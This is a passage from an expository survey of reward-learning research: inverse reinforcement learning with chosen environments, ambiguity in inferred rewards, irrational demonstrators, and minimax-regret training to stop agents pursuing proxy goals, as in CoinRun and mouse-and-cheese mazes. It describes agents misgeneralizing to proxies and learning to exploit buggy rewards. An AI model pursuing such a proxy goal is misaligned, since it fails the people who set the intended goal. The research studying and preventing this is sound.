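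An error of 0.97 is almost as large as the smaller rewards, so the learner could still mistake a square worth 1 for an empty one, but with an error of 0.27 it could tell them apart. Greedy selection also kept improving while the random rules levelled off, perhaps because typical random mazes provided little new information by then. The greedy rule tested was only an approximation that compared ten random mazes each round, so choosing from even a few environments made a large difference.

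### When the learner can't choose the tasks

A personal assistant cannot set up its user's tasks as experiments. Amin, Jiang and Singh studied an agent that acts for the same person in one task after another in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). The person's reward in each task is θ + R. The agent knows R, the reward specific to that task, such as a reward for parking the car. It has to infer θ, which covers what the person cares about in every task, such as not boxing in the neighbouring cars.

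If the agent can choose the tasks, the number of demonstrations it needs grows as log(1/ε), regardless of the number of states. In each state, the person can stay or move to a reference state worth zero. The agent varies R and observes which option the person chooses, so it can start halving without first finding the best and worst states.

If the agent doesn't choose the tasks, it proposes a policy for each one it is given. A policy that falls short of the best by more than ε counts as a mistake, and only then does the person give a demonstration. The agent keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) that contains every θ still possible, and it chooses policies as if the centre were the true θ. After a mistake, the person's policy beats the agent's under the true θ but not under the centre, so the agent can rule out every θ on one side of a plane through the centre. It then draws the smallest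 ellipsoid around the remaining half and uses the new centre as its next estimate.

Each mistake shrinks the ellipsoid's volume, but the ellipsoid always contains a small region around the true θ, so the mistakes must eventually stop. For d unknown rewards, each between −1 and 1, Amin and colleagues prove an upper limit of 2d(d + 1)·ln(4√d/ε) mistakes, or about 1,200 for ten rewards and ε = 0.05. An agent that chose its own tasks could learn all ten rewards to within 0.05 from five demonstrations. The comparison is loose, since 1,200 is a worst-case limit, and the 0.05 limits the loss in a task for the first number and the error in θ for the second. Amin and colleagues also prove that an adversary who picks the tasks can force any algorithm to make a number of mistakes that grows as d·log(1/ε), so some of the gap is unavoidable.

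An agent that makes few mistakes has not necessarily identified θ. If the same task keeps coming up, it can keep copying the first demonstration without learning anything more. The CoinRun agents similarly did well as long as the coin stayed at the end of the level. Amin and colleagues show that the agent has identified θ once no possible task could lead it into another mistake, but an agent that doesn't choose its tasks can't ensure this. It may make a mistake on the next unusual task, and the scheme assumes that the person will be there to notice and that the mistake will do no lasting harm.

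In another setting, the agent has to work in a fixed environment but may set the task reward. If every policy leads to the same states equally often, the agent can learn nothing about θ from the person's behaviour. The more the available policies differ in the states they lead to, the more accurately the agent can infer θ.

### A few demonstrations from an imperfect expert

*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) adapts the choice of environments to human demonstrators, who make mistakes and whose demonstrations are expensive to collect. The learner sees paths instead of whole policies, and gets only a few rounds. It assumes that the expert takes each action with probability proportional to exp(cQ), where Q is the total reward the action leads to and c measures how reliable the expert is. A mistake no longer rules out a reward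 function, so the learner keeps a probability for each one.

The learner chooses environments by their regret. For each environment T, it looks for the policy π that does best on average under its current beliefs. It then works out how much that policy would still lose compared with an agent that knew the reward function, and picks the environment where this loss is largest:

max over T, min over π, of the average over R of [V*(R, T) − V(π, R, T)]

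Here V is what the policy would earn and V* is the most that any policy could earn. Suppose a learner in CoinRun assigns 80% probability to the goal "go right" and 20% to "get the coin". A level with the coin at the right end has no regret, because one policy satisfies both goals. If the coin is moved so that the agent can pursue only one goal, and achieving the intended goal is worth 1, the best policy is to go right, with an expected regret of 0.2. The learner would therefore ask for a demonstration in the level with the moved coin. Related methods choose training levels for agents in a similar way.

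Choosing environments by regret keeps the learner from wasting demonstrations on states that no good policy would visit, which might happen if it looked only for uncertainty. Regret is also close to zero in an unsolvable maze, where every policy does equally badly, so the learner avoids such mazes. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that once the largest regret is zero, acting on the average of the remaining reward functions is optimal in every available environment.

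In one test, a maze had three goal squares worth 1 each and several lava squares worth −1. The learner could place obstacles but not move the goals or the lava, and it saw two expert paths per maze. After three rounds, it had located all three goals and all the lava. When the maze stayed the same, the expert always went to the nearest goal and the learner never found the others. Placing obstacles at random also failed to reveal all the goals, and it can block every route, in which case the learner gets no information from the demonstration.

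The results were less clear on harder control tasks. Kleine Buening and colleagues used a continuous maze and three simulated bodies, and made 30 variants of each task by changing the walls, the gravity or the shape of the body. The expert gave demonstrations in only 20 of the 30, and each learner saw 50 expert paths. New agents then trained on the learned rewards in the other 10. In the table, 100 is the expert's level and 0 is the level of random actions.

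| Task | Environments chosen by regret | Environments chosen at random | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Seeing the expert in several environments usually helped. Choosing the environments by regret led to higher scores than choosing at random in two tasks and slightly lower scores in the other two, but none of the gaps was large compared with the margin of error. Kleine Buening and colleagues found the reward-estimation method unstable, which may have hidden some of the benefit. In Swimmer, an agent that copied the expert's actions scored 130, far better than any agent with a learned reward.

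### Acting on a reward that stays ambiguous

Experiments usually leave several reward functions that fit the data, so the learner needs to know whether the remaining ambiguity matters. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much ambiguity various kinds of feedback leave even with unlimited data. They treat a source of feedback as a function f that turns a reward function into data, and an application as a function g that turns it into a result, such as an optimal policy. The learner can't distinguish R₁ from R₂ if f(R₁) = f(R₂). The ambiguity is harmless if g(R₁) = g(R₂) for all such pairs.

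Surprisingly, an expert who sometimes slips, choosing actions with probability proportional to exp(cQ), reveals more about the reward than an optimal one. An optimal expert shows only which actions are best, while the frequency of each slip shows how much worse the other actions are. Similarly, a judge who errs more often when two outcomes are close reveals the size of the gap as well as which outcome is better, while a judge who never errs reveals only which is better. The learner gains this extra information only if it knows the exact form of the errors and sees each choice many times.

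Even then, some ambiguity remains. For any function Φ of the state, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ leaves the best policy unchanged, because the discounted −Φ(s′) at the next step cancels the γΦ(s′) added at this one.

Most kinds of feedback are good enough for finding an optimal policy in the environment that the data came from, but they may not be enough when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to a bridge or a ditch with equal probability, and the true reward is 1 for the bridge and −1 for the ditch. Only the average, 0, affects behaviour. A reward of −9 for the bridge and 9 for the ditch has the same average, so no demonstration in this environment can distinguish the two. If the action later leads to the bridge 90% of the time, its true average reward is 0.8, but a learner that had inferred the second reward function would estimate −7.2.

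Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an action's transition probabilities change in a new environment, a reward function that fits the old data perfectly can give that action any average reward there. The proof relies on rewards that depend on which state an action leads to, and this particular ambiguity disappears if the reward depends only on the current state and action. They suggest collecting data from several environments, because different kinds of feedback from a single environment tend to leave the same ambiguities about the reward.

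More environments are not always available, so a learner may be left with a set of possible reward functions. Most existing methods pick one arbitrarily and treat it as the truth. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) instead proposes choosing the answer whose worst loss over the whole set is smallest, and reporting that loss as well.

In one example, a driver called Alice passes balls, squares and triangles on a road, which are worth 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 to her. The learner doesn't know these values and has to estimate, from six pieces of feedback, how much Alice prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true answer is 0.39, but the reward functions that fit the feedback give answers from −0.62 to 1.02. The midpoint, 0.2, can be off by at most 0.82, while picking one of these reward functions arbitrarily could lead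 to an error of 1.64.

The range includes zero, so after six pieces of feedback the learner doesn't know which way Alice would rather steer. If the worst loss is too high, Lazzati and Metelli recommend collecting more feedback, or accepting weaker guarantees if no more is available. This gives the learner more options than always deferring to a human when the remaining goals conflict, a policy Shah and colleagues expected to be too cautious. But the guarantee holds only if the true reward function is in the set, which depends on correctly modeling how the demonstrator makes choices.

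### Demonstrators who are not optimal

People depart from optimal behaviour in systematic ways. They forget things, plan only a few steps ahead and weigh losses more heavily than gains. A model that treats mistakes as random does not account for errors that always go in the same direction.

Suppose the demonstrator in the halving search dislikes gambles, and takes one only when q is at least 0.2 higher than the value of staying put. In state B, worth 0.333, this person stays when q is 0.5 and gambles at 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625. The search therefore puts B at 0.53 and, by the same process, C at 0.84 instead of 0.67. Further halvings would only make the estimates more precise around the wrong values. The learner can't detect the error from these experiments, because an optimal demonstrator for whom B is worth 0.533 and C 0.867 would make the same choices.

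*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the problem is general. It describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns reward functions into policies and so contains all the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). For any policy π and any reward function, at least one planner produces π from that reward function, because a planner can return π for every reward function.

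They add this to the representational and experimental kinds of unidentifiability. It is worse than either, because observing the person in more environments may not help. In every environment, someone who always takes the worst action under −R behaves exactly like someone who always takes the best action under R. The halving search would arrive at values close to (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for both people, although the first person's true values are (1, 2/3, 1/3, 0).

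An agent that knows nothing about the planner can't avoid the risk of large losses. Whatever policy it follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest possible. For example, if two options can each be worth anywhere from −1 to 1, choosing the wrong one can lose 2 units of reward, and tossing a coin can still lose 1 on average.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. One of the shortest explanations is that the person wants nothing and follows π regardless. Another is that whatever the person does is worth 1, everything else is worth 0, and the person always takes the highest immediate reward. These explanations need only a description of π and a few extra lines, and any explanation has to contain enough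 to produce π. A sensible account would also have to describe the person's biases, so it should be longer. Reversing both the planner and the reward function in that account gives an equally good one, of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite.

Critics replied that the shortest way to describe a person's policy might be to describe what the person wants and how they think. The absurd explanations would then have to contain the sensible one plus a little extra, which would make them longer. Defenders of the result answered that the absurd explanations leave out biases, so a sensible account always has to add something. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* argues more simply that biases and preferences together contain more information than behaviour does, so behaviour alone cannot reveal them. Even if the critics are right, the sensible account might be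 shorter by only a few lines of code. That margin is fragile because program lengths depend on the programming language, as Armstrong and Mindermann note.

The same debate included a comparison with physics, where scientists divide what they observe into laws and initial conditions. If simplicity can't single out the right division there either, the result is a general limit of simplicity rather than a problem specific to preferences, but that would not help a learner that has to act on what a person wants.

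Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about the planner or the reward function that it can't get from observation. These can be simple. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions. *Preferences and biases* suggests that an AI that understands human concepts well might need only a short pointer to them. "The demonstrator is optimal" and the exp(cQ) model of slips are both normative assumptions, and the guarantees for the halving search, the greedy rule and the regret method each depend on one of these two.

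A well-chosen environment can reveal some wrong assumptions. Suppose the demonstrator who dislikes gambles also had to choose between a short walk to B and a long walk to D, with only worthless squares on the way and no chance involved. These choices would put B at 0.33, while the gambles put it at 0.53. Indifference is the only reward function that fits both, so the learner would know that its assumption was wrong, though not which measurement to trust. The learner could not detect a person who always takes the worst action under −R this way, because that person's choices are perfectly consistent.

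A demonstrator may not have a single reward function to find. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people have limited capacity to think, hold values that they can't measure on one scale, and construct preferences as they go. Someone with no settled preference between B and a gamble between A and D still has to do something when offered the choice. The halving search would turn whatever they did into a number that looks accurate to within 0.05, even though they had no settled preference to measure.

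## Training on the environments where a wrong goal costs most

Langosco and colleagues made the CoinRun agents much better at pursuing the coin by adding levels with moved coins, but they could only do this because they already knew the proxy.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues looked for a training method that doesn't depend on this knowledge. A second program searches for levels where the agent gets much less reward than it could, and the agent trains on those. An agent that ignores the coin does badly wherever the coin is out of its way, so the search should find such levels whatever the proxy is. Kleine Buening and colleagues used a similar measure of lost reward to decide where to ask for demonstrations, but their learner had to infer the reward function. Here the reward function is available in every level, and the aim is to make an agent with a wrong goal lose a lot of reward.

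### Measuring the cost of a wrong goal

The program searches for regret, the shortfall between what a policy earns and what the best policy would have earned. For a policy π in a level θ, the regret is

G(π; θ) = V*(θ) − V(π; θ)

where V(π; θ) is the total discounted reward that π earns on average, and V*(θ) is the most that any policy could earn. If rewards are scaled so that each total lies between 0 and 1, an agent that earns 0.2 in a level where 1 is possible has a regret of 0.8. Its regret on a mix of levels is the average over the mix.

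A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy scores more than C below the best policy under the intended goal. The definition includes "at least one" because there can be several ways to pursue the same proxy. For example, a mouse whose proxy goal is to reach a corner could stay there afterwards or go on to the cheese, and it would do worse under the intended goal if it stayed.

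Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, a change in the mix of levels between training and deployment. A share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the deployment levels are C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. The risk is greatest when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1, because the agent then meets almost no evidence against the proxy before deployment.

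Ordinary reinforcement learning aims for maximum expected value, the highest average reward on the training mix. Real training rarely reaches the exact maximum, so the analysis accepts any policy within a tolerance ε of it:

V(π; training mix) ≥ V*(training mix) − ε

Minimax expected regret judges a policy by the mix of levels where its regret is highest. An adversary, which is a program that tries to make regret as high as possible, chooses this mix to suit the policy. The policy passes if its regret there is within ε of the lowest worst-case regret that any policy could achieve:

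max over mixes of G(π; mix) ≤ [min over π′ of max over mixes of G(π′; mix)] + ε

### What each objective lets through

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training for maximum expected value can fail to rule out a proxy goal. If α ≤ ε, some policy meets the training criterion but pursues the proxy optimally in deployment, with regret above βC there.

For example, suppose that 1% of the training levels are distinguishing, the tolerance is 0.02, and a policy that follows the proxy loses 0.8 in each distinguishing level. The policy loses 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 on average in training. Even if it lost the maximum of 1 in each distinguishing level, its average loss would be only 0.01, which is still within the tolerance. If deployment consists entirely of distinguishing levels, the policy loses 0.8 on average.

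Ordinary training could still exclude this policy if distinguishing levels made up more than 2.5% of the training levels, or if the tolerance fell below 0.008. Both thresholds assume that the policy loses 0.8 on each distinguishing level.

Minimax expected regret excludes the policy whatever the values of α and β. The theorem states that every policy that passes is within ε of the best in deployment:

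V(π; deployment mix) ≥ V*(deployment mix) − ε

The policy can see which level it is in, so one policy could act optimally in every level, and the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy that passes therefore has a regret of at most ε on its worst mix of levels, and so on every mix, including the one in deployment. In the example, the adversary would choose only distinguishing levels, raising the proxy policy's regret to 0.8, 40 times the tolerance. A policy that followed the proxy in some episodes and acted optimally in the rest could pass only if it followed the proxy in at most 2.5% of the episodes in those levels.

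Conversely, any policy that stays within ε of the best on every possible mix of levels passes the minimax test, so the test excludes no policy that would generalize safely. An imperfect adversary still gives a guarantee, but a weaker one. If it always finds a mix whose regret is within 0.1 of the maximum, the bound on regret rises from 0.02 to 0.12.

The result for maximum expected value shows that a bad policy can pass, not that training will find one. Whether it does depends on which features the agent learns easily and in what order. Brown and Young found in their mazes that an agent's existing values can stop new ones from forming. When the second stage of training kept one feature of the first goal and changed another, agents valued the new feature much less than if both had changed. If ordinary training has a similar effect, an early proxy would have an advantage, because it would already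 be earning reward by the time training reaches the first level that distinguishes it from the intended goal.

### Limits of the guarantee

The guarantee is weaker if the agent can't see everything about its level. For example, two mazes might look the same at the start but have cheese on opposite sides, and the agent might have time to visit only one side. Any policy has a regret of at least 0.5 in one of these mazes, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0.5. A policy with a regret of 0.52 in a quite different maze, where it could have had none, would still pass as close to optimal.

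According to *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, once the agent's regret is at or below this minimum on every level, the adversary samples only levels where regret can't fall any further, and learning stagnates even though the agent could still improve on other levels. The paper proposes a refinement called Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a similar refinement could restore the protection.

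Regret compares an agent with the best policy, so it also doesn't show whether the agent is harmful or merely worse than it could be. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make this argument in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* and instead compare an agent with the "baseline value", the value that would result if nobody deployed it. Suppose an agent earns 0.2 in each of two situations where the best policy would earn 1. Its regret is 0.8 in both, but if the baseline is 0 in the first and 0.9 in the second, the agent helps in the first and does damage in the second.

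One way to measure the severity of the damage is by how far the result falls from the baseline towards an "orthogonal value", the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. A minimax guarantee rules out large damage when ε is small and the agent has the option to leave things as they are, because the best policy then does at least as well as the baseline. But when ε is large, or training fails to reach the guarantee, a designer can't tell from the regret alone how bad the outcome is.

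### Why the adversary needs more than low reward

Training on the levels where the agent earns the least, an objective called maximin expected value, fails because those levels may be impossible.

| Maze | Agent earns | Best possible | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the usual corner | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere, agent mostly goes to the corner | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Cheese sealed off by walls | 0 | 0 | 0 |

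An adversary that looks for low reward picks the sealed maze, where the agent can learn nothing, while one that looks for high regret picks the maze with the moved cheese.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues found the same problem in practice. In most of the training mixes they tried, about 80% of the mazes kept by a reward-minimizing adversary were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of the ordinary mazes their generator produced. The resulting agents did badly even when the cheese was in its usual place.

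### Three ways to pick the mazes

Training on high-regret levels comes from unsupervised environment design, in which a "teacher" program chooses the levels for a "student" agent. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the PAIRED method formalized the approach in 2020 as a game between an adversary that generates environments and two agents, a protagonist and an antagonist. The antagonist's score stands in for the best possible one, so the adversary looks for levels where the antagonist does much better than the protagonist. Researchers first promoted the approach as a way to train more capable agents with less data, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues applied it to goals.

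They compared three training methods. The simplest, domain randomization, samples a new batch of levels from the fixed training mix, lets the agent play them, updates the policy with PPO and repeats. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) treats this as a special case of environment design in which the teacher assigns every level the same value and so picks at random. The agent plays 256 games in parallel, so if 1% of levels are distinguishing, a batch contains two or three of them on average.

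Prioritized level replay keeps a store of up to 4,096 levels. In about two-thirds of its cycles, it samples new levels from the training mix, lets the agent play them without learning, estimates the agent's regret and stores the levels with the highest regret. In the remaining cycles, it draws levels from the store, favouring those with high regret, trains the agent on them and updates their regret estimates. A rare level that exposes the proxy can come up repeatedly until the agent does well on it and its regret falls.

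The third method, ACCEL ("adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels"), works like prioritized level replay but also edits the levels that the agent has just trained on. It makes 12 small random changes to each level, such as adding a wall, removing one or moving the mouse's starting point, and stores the new version if the agent's regret there is high. In the main experiments, no edit could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. ACCEL could therefore fill its store with variations on a distinguishing level only after one had come up in the training mix.

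The two methods that use regret require the highest return that any policy could earn in a level, which the "oracle" estimator computes exactly. In a maze with cheese, it finds the length d of the shortest route to the cheese, and the highest possible return is 0.999^(d−1). If the cheese is 21 steps away, this is 0.98. Regret is this value minus the agent's current average return, so an agent that always goes to the corner and earns nothing has a regret of 0.98.

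The other estimator, "max-latest", works only from results of play, subtracting the agent's current average return in a level from the highest return it has ever achieved there. If the agent has never reached the cheese in that level, the highest return is 0, so the estimate is 0 instead of 0.98. If it once reached the cheese by accident after 101 steps, the highest return is about 0.90, and the estimate will be high whenever the agent goes back to ignoring the cheese. This estimator works in any environment with a reward function, but it depends on the agent doing the right thing by accident at least once.

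### How rare the distinguishing mazes can be

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these methods on a simulated mouse in mazes of 13 by 13 squares. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, and also trained agents on 0% and 100%. They then tested all the agents on levels meant to be distinguishing, though the random generator made a few of them unsolvable or non-distinguishing.

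| Environment | Most training levels | Distinguishing levels | Share that domain randomization needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish on the same square | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

The first two tasks reward only the cheese, and the proxies are the corner and the dish. In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns a reward of 1 for each chest it opens, using up a key each time. An agent that values keys for their own sake does almost as well as one that values only chests when keys are scarce, but it wastes time collecting keys it will never use when they are plentiful. This task fits the formal definitions only roughly, because even a mouse that values only chests sometimes does best by collecting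 several keys before opening a chest.

At shares below those in the table, agents trained with domain randomization scored well on ordinary levels but pursued the proxy on distinguishing ones. The 10% figure is well above the 2% that greatly improved the CoinRun agents.

In Cheese in the Corner, every method that used regret worked when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, and some worked with fewer. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three environments at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%. With the settings used, it would have drawn roughly 1.6 million new mazes in a run on either cheese task, of which only about 16 would have been distinguishing at the 0.001% share. Every other combination failed below some share. Prioritized level replay with max-latest was the least robust overall of the methods that used regret.

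Finding and storing levels takes extra play, which roughly doubled the time for each run. But training longer with domain randomization did not give the same benefit. In Cheese on a Dish, domain randomization gradually stopped misgeneralizing when 0.1% of the levels were distinguishing and training continued past 200 million steps. At lower shares, even after 1.5 billion steps, it did not perform as well as most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million.

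The advantage also depended on how prominent the proxy was. The agents saw each maze as a stack of grids, with one grid for the cheese and, in the main experiments, six identical ones for the dish. With only one grid for the dish, all the methods were fairly robust, even when distinguishing levels were rare. Adding more dish grids made domain randomization much more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret-based methods. The repeated grids biased the network towards the dish, so the 1% threshold for this task reflects the number of dish grids the experimenters chose.

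Training on high-regret levels can also help when the distinguishing levels are less varied than those the agent will meet later. In one experiment, the cheese in the distinguishing levels was always within a square region around the corner, but in the tests it could be anywhere in the maze. Domain randomization did poorly for every size of region, while the regret-based methods sometimes learned to find the cheese throughout the maze. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because it applies only to levels that the adversary could choose.

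Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested one agent from each set-up in a single maze, moving the cheese between 122 places. Agents succeeded in more places with better methods and more distinguishing levels, but some still had "blind spots" where they failed. An agent can therefore have a high average score and still ignore the intended goal in particular situations.

### When play underestimates regret

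ACCEL's worst result came in Keys and Chests with the max-latest estimator, where it did worse than domain randomization. With few chests in a distinguishing maze, the agent is unlikely to score highly by chance, so the estimator has no good result to compare the agent's performance with.

Suppose the best policy could open three chests in a distinguishing maze almost immediately, for a return close to 3. The agent spends its time on keys and opens one chest every time, so its true regret is about 2. The max-latest estimate is 0 because the agent has never opened more than one chest there. In an ordinary maze, the agent has opened three chests once and now opens two on average, so the estimate is 1. An adversary that relies on these estimates would choose the ordinary maze.

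Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that neither method increased the share of distinguishing levels in this environment when it used max-latest. ACCEL appears to have been affected more because it can edit levels, which gave it more ways to follow a misleading estimate. The exact estimator worked because the mazes are small enough to check all 21,600 orders of collecting keys and chests that could be optimal, which isn't possible for most realistic tasks.

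Random rewards would cause the opposite error, an overestimate of regret. If a maze gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the agent does, every policy averages 0.5, so regret is 0. But the highest recorded return would soon be 1, and the max-latest estimate would stay near 0.5 throughout training. The program would keep returning to this maze, much as a novelty-seeking agent can get stuck at a screen of static.

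### When edits cannot move the cheese

The adversary can't find distinguishing levels if the training mix has none and edits can't create any. In the main experiments, edits moved the walls and the mouse but never changed the cheese's position relative to the corner or the dish. The regret-based methods therefore also failed when the share of distinguishing levels was 0.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried other rules for editing levels. With "unrestricted" edits, the last change to each level could move the cheese anywhere or change whether keys or chests were scarce. ACCEL could then fill its store with distinguishing levels and prevent misgeneralization even when the training mix contained no such levels.

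A more limited version redrew the level's type at the end of each edit, with the same odds as the training mix. If 1% of the training levels were distinguishing, an edited copy of a distinguishing level had a 99% chance of becoming ordinary. This version could turn ordinary levels into distinguishing ones, but it did worse than the main version because it lost most of the distinguishing levels it had found. A mixture of the two rules, which left the type alone in about 35% of edits, performed in between.

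The designer didn't have to know that the mouse was pursuing the corner, but someone had to let edits move the cheese. In Shah and colleagues' example of the scheduling assistant, a simulator that varied only restaurants, times and guests would never have produced a week in which people couldn't meet in person. With a search by regret, designers don't have to guess the proxy, but they do have to build a space of levels broad enough to expose it. This is easier, because one broad space can expose many proxies, but a feature that everyone overlooks may stay fixed in every level.

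Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to simulators and learned models of the world as ways to train on a very wide range of situations. If none of those situations distinguishes the intended goal from a wrong one, they point to other methods, such as asking an expert.

### When the reward is wrong in rare levels

The proof works for whatever reward function the adversary uses, so a mistake in that function becomes part of the goal the agent is trained to pursue. Suppose a bug in one maze out of a thousand gives the mouse a reward of 1 for touching a certain wall and nothing for reaching the cheese. In ordinary training, a mouse that ignores the wall loses an average of 0.001, which is within a tolerance of 0.02. Under minimax expected regret, its regret in that maze is 1, so the adversary would keep choosing mazes with the bug until the mouse learned to touch the wall.

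Ordinary training has an advantage when the reward function contains rare errors, because it can ignore them for the same reason that it ignores rare evidence against a proxy. An adversary that uses only regret can't distinguish such errors from evidence against a proxy, since the agent earns much less than it could in both cases. This matters because reward functions are most likely to be wrong in unusual situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the intended goal as uncertain in the rare levels that distinguish it from a proxy, and encourage safe behaviour despite the uncertainty.

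Reliable reward is harder to get as environments become more general. In a maze, a few lines of code can check whether the mouse has reached the cheese. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes ZeroGUI, which trains agents to operate computer interfaces. A vision-language model invents the tasks and estimates the rewards from screenshots, so people need to write fewer checks by hand. An adversary that searched these tasks for high regret would also find tasks where the model had misjudged a screenshot.

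### Larger environments and language models

Later work estimates regret when the best policy can't be computed. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) studies mazes with a key and a locked door. In most random mazes the agent can walk around the door, so only a few require the key. Regret estimates such as max-latest tend to miss those few because the agent has rarely solved them. In larger mazes, random sampling seldom finds useful levels, so replay methods fail.

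Mead and colleagues instead trained a generator that builds the maze as the agent explores it. They estimate regret from the agent's own predictions of future reward. If the agent reaches a position where it predicts a reward of 0.9 and then earns nothing, the drop counts as regret, as long as the agent has solved the maze at least once. Agents trained this way did better than those trained with earlier methods, especially in larger mazes.

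These experiments tested whether agents could solve hard levels, and the method may work less well when the problem is a wrong goal. An agent with a proxy goal may also have learned the wrong predictions, as the CoinRun agent did when it came to expect the most reward next to the end wall. If an agent expects no reward from cheese in an unusual place, its expected reward doesn't drop when it walks past the cheese. Another problem is that unsolved mazes get a score of 0, so that the program doesn't waste time on impossible ones. An agent that always goes to the corner might never solve a maze with moved cheese, and the program would then discard a maze the agent needed to train on.

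Some researchers choose levels by "learnability" instead of estimating regret. Learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* does this. The score is highest, at 0.25, for levels the agent solves half the time. If an agent reaches the moved cheese by accident in 5% of attempts, the level scores only 0.0475, and if it never reaches the cheese, the level scores 0. Learnability would therefore tend to favour levels that improve the agent's skill over those that most clearly expose a wrong goal.

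Language models can generate much more varied environments. In *SPADE* (2026), a language model writes tasks for a reasoning agent, with a short hint for each task. The system estimates regret from how much the hint improves the agent's result. If the agent succeeds only with the hint, the task has high regret and is worth training on. If it succeeds without the hint, it has already mastered the task, and if it fails even with the hint, the task is probably too hard.

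*SPADE* uses this method to improve reasoning and reports scores on eight benchmarks, which don't test for goal misgeneralization. But hints could help where max-latest failed, because the agent would no longer have to find the right behaviour by accident. In CoinRun, a hint to collect the coin wherever it is could show how much an agent loses by running to the right, if the agent can understand and follow the hint.

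Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect minimax regret to remain useful as systems improve, because a more capable system should also be a better adversary that can find or build rarer situations. This depends on the adversary measuring regret against the intended goal. If one model designs the environments, writes the hints and does the tasks, it may misunderstand that goal in the same way in all three roles. For example, if it mistakes the goal for running right, its hint to run right would not improve the score of an agent that already does so, and the estimated regret would be 0.

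## Forming rival reward hypotheses and asking a person to choose

Training on high-regret levels requires a reward function that gives correct scores even in rare situations. Designers often don't have one, but they may be able to collect unlabelled examples of such situations. A learner can use these examples to find which goals are consistent with its feedback, and then ask a person which of them is right. This approach, known as diversification, began with programs that classify images and text.

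### Several classifiers that fit the same labels

Suppose every labelled photograph of a cow has grass in the background and every photograph of a camel has sand. A classifier could label every photograph correctly from either the animal or the background. Ordinary training settles on one, usually whichever is easier to learn. Training several classifiers separately doesn't help much, because they tend to learn the same simple features.

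*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) used this example to introduce DivDis, which learns several classifiers and then picks one. It trains a single neural network with several outputs, or "heads", which share internal features but act as separate classifiers. Each head has to label the training photographs correctly. Training also pushes the heads to give different answers on unlabelled photographs from the setting where people will use the network, including some of cows on sand.

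Rewarding the heads for disagreeing as often as possible would backfire. A second head could rely on the background just like the first, but reverse its answers on the unlabelled photographs. Lee and colleagues instead push the answers towards statistical independence. They minimize the mutual information, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's:

I = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

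Here p(a, b) is the share of unlabelled photographs to which the first head answers a and the second answers b, while p(a) and p(b) are the shares for each head on its own. The sum runs over all pairs of answers. Take 100 unlabelled photographs, with 25 for each combination of animal and background:

| What the two heads use | Photographs they disagree on | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Both use the background | 0 | 1 bit |
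| One uses the background, the other reverses its answers | 100 | 1 bit |
| One uses the background, the other uses the animal | 50 | 0 |

A head that labels every input "cow" would also have no mutual information with the others. DivDis therefore adds a term that keeps each head's overall proportion of cows and camels close to what the designer expects.

A person labels a few of the new photographs, and DivDis keeps the head that gets the most right. One photograph of a cow on sand would be enough here. The person can also choose a head without labelling anything, by looking at which parts of a training image influenced each head. Lee and colleagues tried this on images that joined a handwritten digit to a picture of a car or truck. A heat map of a single image showed that one head used the digit and the other used the vehicle.

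Lee and colleagues' main test used images of birds against land or water. They removed the mismatched images from the training set, leaving waterbirds only on water and landbirds only on land. They scored each classifier by its accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background. Ordinary training scored 7.0%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because the classifier had learned the background. The best earlier method for such problems scored 47.1%, and DivDis scored 82.4% with two heads and 16 labels. Even with four labels, DivDis did better than two methods that retrained a classifier on 128 labels. The heads had to be pushed apart, since choosing between two separately trained classifiers scored only 36.0%.

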